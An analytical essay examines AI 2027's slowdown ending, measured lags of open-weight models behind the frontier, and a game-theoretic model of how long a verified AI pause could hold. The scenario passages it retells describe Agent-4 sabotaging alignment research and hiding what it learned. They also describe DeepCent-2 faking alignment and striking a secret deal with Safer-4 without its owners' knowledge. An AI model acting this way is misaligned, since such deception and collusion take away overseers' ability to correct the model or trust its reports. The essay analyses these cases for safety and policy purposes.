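# Near-frontier open-weight models and the feasibility of AI 2027's slowdown ending

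## What the slowdown ending assumes about China and about open models

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast of AI development written as a story. It runs month by month from mid-2025 to the end of the decade and splits in October 2027 into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit he founded. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text for general readers. It came out on 3 April 2025 and reached readers well outside the field, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

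The stated aim of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote each period by asking what would happen next. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. According to a November 2025 note in the web edition, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, but their medians were somewhat later.

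The team first wrote the race ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone, because it seemed to them the most plausible course. For the slowdown ending, they then looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control from the same starting point. They do not recommend this ending, and they think it makes optimistic technical assumptions. In July 2026 they published their recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a proposal, whereas the earlier work was a prediction. A flaw in the slowdown ending therefore doesn't undermine the team's recommendation. The ending is still worth examining closely because it is specific, with dates and quantities, about things that most discussions of slowing down leave vague, such as the size of the lead, the amount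 of computing power and the kind of treaty.

### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model is a very large neural network whose abilities are stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that connect its parts. Training sets those numbers and takes enormous computing power ("compute"), which analysts often count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Running the finished model is called inference, and a single run needs only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or adds a skill, and it takes far less compute than the original training.

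The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets others use the model only through a service, if at all. It can monitor what users do, refuse some of them, and switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, even if the training data and code stay private, and the developer can't switch off those copies. Refusals trained into the model are also weak protection, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* makes this point against developers who rely on such guardrails.

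A model's weights are stored as a file. In the scenario, the file for Agent-2, a leading model, is about 2.5 terabytes. Chinese intelligence steals it in February 2027 in 25 pieces of 100 gigabytes, from 25 servers, in under two hours.

### How China becomes DeepCent

The story follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues name DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as real Chinese firms with strong projects, and explain that they invented DeepCent to avoid singling one out.

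At the start of the scenario, DeepCent is one of several standout Chinese AI companies. It is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has some 12% of the world's AI compute. In mid-2026, the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party decides to nationalise AI research. At first the companies only share ideas while they finish their own workloads. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and split jobs between their datacentres, and over a year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The state builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing for the staff, and sends it more than 80% of China's new AI chips, and later nearly all of them. By August 2027 the zone holds 60% of the national compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents. DeepCent uses another 15%, outside the zone, for lower-stakes work.

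AI 2027 never says what happens to the open-weight models that Chinese companies had been releasing. The reader has to infer that the releases stop, since a state that moves its researchers into a guarded compound would be unlikely to let them publish their results online. The omission is a little odd, because AI 2027's own evidence for how close China was in early 2025 is DeepSeek's R1, whose weights the company published.

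Open models are nearly absent elsewhere too. In early 2026, "an open-weights model" is among several released systems that match or exceed Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model a few months earlier. No other open-weights model appears in the story after that. The phrase "open source" occurs only once, in the weeks after the October 2027 vote, as something activists talk about alongside a universal basic income. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"* objects to this omission.

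### The American slowdown

By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any human. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it, and that it is sabotaging the research meant to correct this. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks a memo about the findings to the *New York Times*, and the decision falls to an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

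Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the memory bank through which its copies shared their thoughts, so they have to message each other in English that weaker models can read. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies can no longer agree on a story, so they contradict one another. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inside of neural networks and was hiding this so that it could build a successor loyal to itself. This convinces OpenBrain's leadership to shut it down and go back to older models.

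The replacement, Safer-1, builds on the older Agent-2. Its designers remove the private vector language that Agent-4 thought in and make the new model reason in plain English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plots as it forms them. The tradeoff is a lower R&D multiplier, the scenario's measure of how much faster AI research goes with AI help than with humans alone. Agent-4 had reached 70x, but Safer-1 barely reaches 20x, at which one week yields the algorithmic progress of 20 unaided weeks. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress; added compute accounts for the other half.

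In November 2027 the President moves to protect what is left of the lead. He uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders had already agreed to this, and they receive token payments and join the governing body of the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share.

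Even so, by December the two sides have models of similar ability. China fears that having less compute will now put it at a disadvantage, wants a mutual slowdown, and is considering war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss doing nothing, going to war, halting development, merging both efforts into one international project, and creating an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they end up doing nothing. Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to verify a deal, but neither government is convinced that these would detect cheating, and neither wants to appear to give in. The US tightens its export controls and requires location tracking on chips.

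| Month | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 25x | 10x | OpenBrain two months ahead |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 (70x) gives way to Safer-1 (20x) | no figure | gap closing |
| December 2027 | no figure | no figure | roughly level |
| January 2028 | Safer-2, level with Agent-4 in October | DeepCent-1, no figure | roughly level |
| February 2028 | Safer-3, 200x | DeepCent-1, 150x | OpenBrain slightly ahead |
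| April–July 2028 | Safer-4, superintelligent | DeepCent-2, superhuman | OpenBrain ahead |

In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is readable, aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. By that measure the slowdown has lasted about three months. Only OpenBrain's side slowed down, and it asked for nothing in return. DeepCent's staff suspect that their own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but they see no way to stop without falling further behind, so they pick an alignment method that seems good to everyone in the room and carry on.

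Nobody slows down after January in the "slowdown" ending, which is easy to forget when people cite the scenario as a case of successful restraint. Safer-3 arrives in February with a multiplier of 200x, against 150x for DeepCent-1. When asked for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers a plan for a "mirror life" organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. It also sets out three strategies for the President, who chooses to race rather than hold back or make a deal. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence with Safer-4 in April, some in the project beg for more time to check whether the model is safe, but the company refuses because DeepCent is too close.

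### The treaty of July 2028

In June the two governments hold a summit, with AI advisers on both sides steering the talks. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The Americans offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They then run an American-designed test on their own machines, where DeepCent-2 may well control the result, and the model passes.

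In July, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without its owners' knowledge. It admits that it cares nothing for China and asks what it would get in return for betraying the country. The two systems quickly agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources of space and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. They also draft a "decoy" treaty for the public that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 truthfully reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

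One mechanism enforces both bargains. The two systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first imperative is to uphold the treaty regardless of later orders or retraining, and they design chips that can run nothing else. From August, both countries replace their old chips at the same pace so that neither gains by breaking off halfway. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a country that defects when 30% of the replacement is done, and so has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. The replacement takes months, and in October 2028 the new chips are still a minority. Around 2030, the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years.

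The race ending also has a Consensus-1. It appears in 2029, with the same exchange of chips under international monitoring, but it serves two misaligned AIs that want to avoid fighting each other. The treaty mechanism is thus much the same in both endings, and humanity survives in one of them because the American AI is aligned. Neither ending includes a negotiated pause. In November 2027 of the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders talk the President out of it.

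### What has to hold for this to work

In 2026 the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of models that trail the frontier by months, but several parts of the plot depend on them keeping such weights private.

The first assumption is that China has one project in one place. A single project is easier to negotiate with and to spy on, and the United States can also sabotage it. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow Chinese progress by about 25% in December 2027 and by 40% in February 2028. The zone is most vulnerable through its chip deliveries, its power supply and its few human staff. If half a dozen companies posted their weights for anyone to copy, the United States would have no comparable way to sabotage the work already published. Open weights would help in one respect, though. The June summit fails because the Americans cannot look inside DeepCent-2.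 If China had routinely published its weights, the Americans could at least have examined DeepCent-2's predecessors without asking permission and shown Beijing what they found.

The plot also depends on capability staying with the company that developed it, OpenBrain or DeepCent. Frontier weights cross a border only once, in a state operation that takes years of infiltration, and OpenBrain then closes most of the connections it used. Shutting down Agent-4 works because every copy is on OpenBrain's machines. Closing the five American rivals seems, from the text, to work for the same reason. Neither step would remove copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

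*AI 2027* comes close to this problem in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a distilled model trained on the outputs of the larger Agent-3 to copy its abilities at a tenth of the cost. A week before the release, outside evaluators fine-tune it on public data about biological weapons and find it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. OpenBrain had kept such data out of Agent-3's training, but it is easy to add back. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. The public is protected because the model runs on OpenBrain's servers and resists manipulation there. Nobody else publishes an equally capable model later in the scenario. Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), explains this by saying that open models are a year or two behind and the whole intelligence explosion takes about that long. His explanation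 depends on the measured size of the lag.

Countries other than the US and China have little influence over events in the scenario. European leaders demand a pause and then call for their own AI effort, but they lack the ability to mount one. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. The Middle East, Africa and South America watch "uneasily" as they lose influence. America's closest intelligence allies get limited access to a few copies of Agent-3 through a service the US government controls. All of this is reasonable if countries can get a strong model only by building or stealing one.

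AI 2027 gives countries other than the United States and China little to do, though its figures imply that they hold a substantial share of the world's AI compute. In late 2027 the United States has 70% and China about 10%, which leaves about 20% for everyone else. Another 20% of the world total is in the United States, but in small clusters or critical applications that OpenBrain cannot easily absorb. Roughly two-fifths of the world's AI compute therefore belongs to neither the leading American project nor the Chinese one. This compute is too scattered to train a rival to Safer-3, which is why the scenario can leave it out. But inference is much less demanding than training, so the owners of those chips could run near-frontier models if the weights were public.

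The last assumption, which the treaty depends on, is that hard power follows the majority of chips. The two AIs don't need to track down every chip, because once a supermajority of chips on both sides of the Pacific runs Consensus-1, whoever wants to attack the other country must first win a civil war. An appendix on verification adds that small secret datacentres could not keep up in research with large monitored ones. This is a good argument for two governments that each fear the other will win, but it has less force against someone who is not trying to win. A group that wants to make a pathogen with a downloaded model needs enough chips to run it for long enough, no matter who holds the majority.

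The story contains an answer to this. The infrastructure that runs Consensus-1 is also tasked with finding hidden datacentres, and a superintelligence with the resources of two great powers might find a small cluster as readily as a large one. But that enforcement begins in the second half of 2028, after both sides have built superintelligence. A slowdown in the ordinary sense, which held AI below that level for years while people worked on alignment, would have to deal with the published weights without a superintelligence's help.

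## How far open models lag, and whether the lag makes them irrelevant

How much open-weight models would hinder a slowdown depends first on how good they are. Alexander left them out of the story because he considered them a year or two behind. Nearly every measurement from 2026 puts the lag below a year, and several put it near four months.

Testers measure the lag by finding how long ago the best closed model was last at the level of today's best open model. The lag doesn't measure how much better the best closed model is now, although people often treat the two as the same.

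### What the tests find

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open models lag in general ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to results on many benchmark tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model beat that leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

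The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be the higher of the two. The leader was 8 index points ahead (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

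Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, shows why the choice of test matters. Its ECI of 151.6 falls between those of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But its uncertainty range runs from 148 to 159, wide enough to include GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the hacking skills of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that tested particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it.

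AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which an attack takes many steps. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On that range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally through most of 2025.

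AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged the model's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

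The boldest claims of a shrinking lag came in July 2026 with Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag. Kimi K3 then beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap was approaching "a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

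This claim looks too strong. The two government institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found it significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

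Scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite measure, have changed a lot in a short time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on 1 September 2026. In a later reading, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

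The gap grew from 3 points to 18, but the two figures are not on the same scale. American companies did release stronger models in those months, but Artificial Analysis also changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones. The newest estimate in days is much less dramatic. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

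| What the testers measured | Date | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Jan 2023–Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Jan–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Overall ability, CAISI | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch | Sept 2026 | about 7 months |
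| Hacking index, Epoch | Oct 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Earlier closed-model scores, Raschka | Dec 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The furniture and hacking figures come from the running list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 may be an example. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote that asks models to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. Part of the contrast may arise because GPQA is nearly solved, so every strong model scores above 90% and there is little room for differences between them.

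A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from the team behind the WeirdML coding benchmark, covers 17 benchmarks. The team set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview did in September 2024. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

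The figure from private tests could be too high, though. Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and these companies sometimes serve the models badly. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could only have helped closed models. The team used an AI model to judge which data points to accept, then overruled it in several cases. The private tests are a good reason to doubt the four-month figure, but I wouldn't replace it with ten months.

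Open models may lag further on long tasks, which is a second reason for doubt. AISI found a lag of seven months in its simulated attacks and four months on its short tasks, though it calls the longer figure weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks. METR measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla fitted a curve to METR's data and got a lag of only 4.4 months, but that fit may rest on little data. According to a commenter under the WeirdML team's post, the last Chinese model METR had tested was Kimi K2 of November 2025, which managed 58-minute tasks. That is about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, which would make the lag about nine months.

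All these figures also compare open models only with closed models that people outside the company could test. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. In *AI 2027*, the model that prompts the decision in October 2027 runs only on OpenBrain's machines, so the lag behind it is the public lag plus however long the company has held it back, which outsiders can't measure.

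Sources also disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found it shrinking for hacking. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Tom's Hardware expects a lag of up to nine months if the United States keeps closing the loopholes through which Chinese companies rent chips and American companies get better at preventing distillation. But a small lag is weak evidence that a model is useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

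For released models, then, four to ten months covers most of the evidence. Alexander's "year or two" was too long, at least for 2026.

### The exchange with Kokotajlo

The LessWrong post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"*, published soon after the scenario, assumes that open models were then about a year behind but argues that they still matter. Their risks are harder to contain than those of closed models, and frontier models were already showing expert-level skill in virology in 2025. Open models are also available to more malicious users. North Korea, Iran or Russia may never train a frontier model, but each could combine a year-old open model with its hackers, weapons and computing power, and some individuals would deliberately set a model loose.

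The critic's last argument is that slowing the leading companies may well reduce the chance that they lose control of their own models, but it also gives people more time to make a pathogen with AI help before "the superintelligent AI policeman" arrives. Making such a pathogen requires less AI capability than a takeover does.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he expected no engineered super-virus through 2027, because open models would not be good enough to do the work alone and few groups want such a thing. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of, for example, ten groups that would love to build one and lack only the know-how that a model could supply.

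The critic then turned to 2028–2030, using the scenario's own dates. In February 2028 of the scenario, Safer-3 can plan the release of a mirror-life organism, so with a one-year lag anyone could download that ability in February 2029. The critic also asked why a rogue AI with 2027 abilities would be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028.

Kokotajlo replied that during an intelligence explosion a year is "so long that it means irrelevance". He granted that in 2028 a minor lab might publish a model as good as the best one from February 2027. But by then, he argued, many superintelligences would be working in the economy and the military, and with access to American intelligence data they would probably discover any terrorist group building a bioweapon. If mirror life got out anyway, they would know how to stop it, or at least how to keep people safe while it wrecked the biosphere.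 He said twice that he was not confident in this. When the critic asked for evidence that a year means irrelevance, he pointed to the scenario's own research on the speed of takeoff.

Kokotajlo is surely right that a model far behind the leader is irrelevant in the sense that it can't win a race against it. But it may still be dangerous, because a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen doesn't become less able to do so when a better model appears elsewhere. The protection against that danger comes from the surveillance and the countermeasures, which can't exist without the superintelligences.

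### Turning months into distance

The scenario's R&D multiplier allows a rough test of the first claim. Multiply the lag by the leader's multiplier, and the result is the amount of algorithmic progress between leader and follower, counted in months at the human pace:

distance = lag × multiplier

At a multiplier of 1x, an open model that lags by four months is four months of progress behind. At 20x, the speed of Safer-1, the same lag equals 80 months of progress, or nearly seven years. The gap between that open model and the leader might be like the gap between a chatbot from 2020 and one from 2026.

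The multiplier leaves out compute, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of AI progress. If the supply of chips keeps growing at its ordinary rate, only the algorithmic half speeds up, so a 20x multiplier makes overall progress 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 times the normal rate.

| Leader's multiplier | Algorithmic progress in four months | All progress, with compute growing as usual |
|---|---|---|
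| 1x (human pace) | 4 months | 4 months |
| 20x (Safer-1) | 80 months | 42 months |
| 70x (Agent-4) | 280 months | 142 months |
| 200x (Safer-3) | 800 months | 402 months |

The bottom rows are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether 33 years of progress at the present rate are there to be had.

According to Mozilla's fit, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which means the closed leader can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the open model can. If the leader manages 12-hour tasks, the open model manages tasks of about seven hours. If progress were 10.5 times faster and the lag stayed the same, the lag would cover 8.4 doublings, a ratio of about 340. The open model would then manage only two-minute tasks when the leader managed 12-hour ones.

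The multiplier also applies only to the leader. The lag stays at four months only if developers of open models speed up too. Without comparable AI help, they would fall further behind in calendar time as well. But followers also learn from the leader through distillation, published research and theft, which the formula leaves out. Faster research on algorithms also doesn't make cells grow faster in a laboratory, so a large gap in AI research need not mean an equally large gap in the practical ability to do harm or prevent it.

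Mowshowitz suggests that something like this has begun. He thinks Kimi K3 trails by fewer months than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now". Epoch's index doesn't show this up to May 2026, since 7 points over three months and 8 points over four are both roughly two points a month.

### When the protection arrives

The second claim, about surveillance, depends on timing. Open models gain a dangerous ability one lag after frontier models do, and the world is exposed from then until strong defences exist. In *AI 2027*, frontier models have the dangerous ability by July 2027, when the government fears what terrorists could do with the weights of Agent-3-mini. Superintelligence arrives nine months later, in April 2028.

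A lag longer than nine months therefore leaves no exposed period, and Kokotajlo's argument assumed a lag of a year. With the seven-month lag that AISI found on long attacks, an equally capable open model would appear in February 2028, two months before Safer-4. With a four-month lag, it would appear in November 2027, five months before Safer-4. The exposed period could be shorter than these estimates, because open developers would probably fall further behind as the leader accelerated, and a company might decide against publishing such a model. It could also be longer, because superintelligence would need time after April to build the surveillance that Kokotajlo describes.

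His reply is therefore reasonable within the scenario, though weaker than it looked with a one-year lag. It works because progress in the scenario never stops. Even during the slowdown the multiplier is 20x, and it starts climbing again after about three months.

In a real pause, it would hardly matter whether open models are four or ten months behind. If the two governments had agreed in October 2027 to hold AI below superintelligence for three years, and the defences arrived in April 2031 instead of April 2028, a four-month lag would leave 41 months of exposure instead of five. A ten-month lag would still leave 35. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the team's own recommendation, puts superintelligence in 2040, so the protection in Kokotajlo's reply would be missing for more than a decade.

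Open models would also become more relevant during a pause, because the leader would stop advancing and the followers could catch up. Much depends on when the pause begins. If frontier development stopped before anyone had built a model as dangerous as Agent-3-mini, open developers would have no such model to distil or imitate. In the scenario, the vote comes three months too late to stop development before that point.

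Some of the protection would remain. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become public, and those months are useful at any speed of progress. Kokotajlo's first answer, that few groups want to build a super-virus, doesn't depend on speed either. In a pause, though, it would have to remain true for years, even as more and more people could download the models.

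## How quickly a rival and its public models catch a slowed leader

The lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the leader stops, the follower may need more or less time than that to catch up. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this catch-up time the forward-looking gap. It has to be forecast, using assumptions about compute, talent and how much new AI speeds up research.

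*AI 2027* forecasts that DeepCent makes up its two-month lag in about two months after the shutdown of Agent-4. But part of the gap closes because OpenBrain goes back to an older model. A leader that kept its best model and only stopped improving it should stay ahead for longer.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how long a follower would take to catch a leader that has halted, under one set of assumptions. He then examines how long two rivals could sustain a joint pause.

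### The follower's equation

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI systems can do all the engineering work of machine learning. At 1, they surpass human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed crosses the scale in 18 months, and the follower chases it according to this equation:

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and t is time in months. In words:

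follower's speed = own research + a fixed share of the gap

The own-research term has three factors. The constant a_B is the speed the follower could manage alone at the start. The exponential is the growth of its research capacity, which doubles once a year because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the speedup from using AI in AI research. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast when F_B is 1 as when it is 0.

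Gan calls the other term diffusion, the transfer of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, 10.6% in the main example. If the follower overtakes the leader, diffusion stops because the follower has nothing left to copy.

When the leader halts, the follower's own research carries on, but diffusion weakens as the gap shrinks. The catch-up time is therefore longer than the lag. A simpler version of the model, in which own research runs at a constant speed a, gives the time directly:

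catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × gap / a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. A follower that had been keeping pace with no help from the leader (u = 0) would close a six-month gap in six months. If u is about 3.9, so that four-fifths of the follower's speed at the halt comes from diffusion, the same gap takes twelve months to close. The follower closes about 69% of it in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

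### Where the twelve months come from

Nobody has measured the twelve-month catch-up time. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies from August 2026. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

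Gan then calculated that, for both numbers to hold, diffusion must supply 81% of initial progress and the follower's own research the rest. This share is derived from the two judgements, so it can't be evidence for them. It is also sensitive to them. For example, in the simpler version, a twelve-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

Under the calibration, the follower's own research runs at 0.131 times the leader's full speed when both have the same capability on the same date. That is the speed 1.7% of the leader's compute would deliver. The 1.7% figure looks low, because Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says Chinese and open-model developers have roughly a tenth of the frontier companies' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models)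 combined.

Under Gan's assumptions, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has about 0.32 of the leader's research speed. At that speed, Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion gives about 11 months to close a six-month gap. So even if the 81% is badly wrong, such a developer could plausibly catch up in about a year. Any diffusion would shorten that time, so twelve months looks more like the long end of the range than the middle.

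A follower with more compute catches up much sooner. One that has the same compute as the leader, starts six months behind and learns nothing from it catches up in 4.4 months. The leader took six months to make the same progress because it had fewer chips then.

A leader could also slow down without stopping. It keeps its lead for good if its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own. In Gan's calibration, that takes only about 0.86% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. A leader that cuts that share to 0.5% while using 25% for safety loses the lead after about 20 months. These thresholds are low because the follower's research is weak. If it ran at 0.32 of the leader's speed, the leader would need about 5% of its compute to stay ahead. Even if the follower never overtakes it, the leader has less and less time to react if the gap keeps shrinking.

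### Why a joint pause runs out of time

In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models and continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, and neither side concedes anything. The danger is that one restarts in secret, and the other must discover this and restart too before it is overtaken.

That becomes harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. A secret program that begins in the second year starts from the same models as one that begins on the first day, but it has far more compute, so it makes the same progress in less time.

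| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch the frozen leader | Monitoring needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

The last column gives the rate at which inspectors would have to discover a secret program, in findings per month. Gan derives it from a small game between the two governments. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors detect the breakout in time, the other country restarts and both race, getting 1.0 each.

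A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if the cheating works and loses 1.5 if it fails, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches 32%. A low rate of monitoring is enough if there are twelve months to detect the cheating, but the rate has to be twice as high if there are only six.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the deal. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan sets the cost at 27 per unit of monitoring, so the most either country will pay for is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to reach the 32% chance. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the monitoring needed costs more than the deal is worth.

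Two changes would extend the date:

- If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify this, a catastrophe during the pause becomes less likely. Gan lowers the assumed risk from 10% to 6.8%. Complying is then worth more and cheating is less tempting, and cooperation holds through month 25.5.
- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so from then on it would end before a secret program could catch up.

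Other changes make a deal less feasible. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules one out from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if either a country needs two months to restart after an alarm or compute doubles every three months. Against a follower with equal compute, no deal is possible even at the baseline cost, because 4.4 months is less than 6.89. Gan wrote the paper partly to test *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for a five-year pause.

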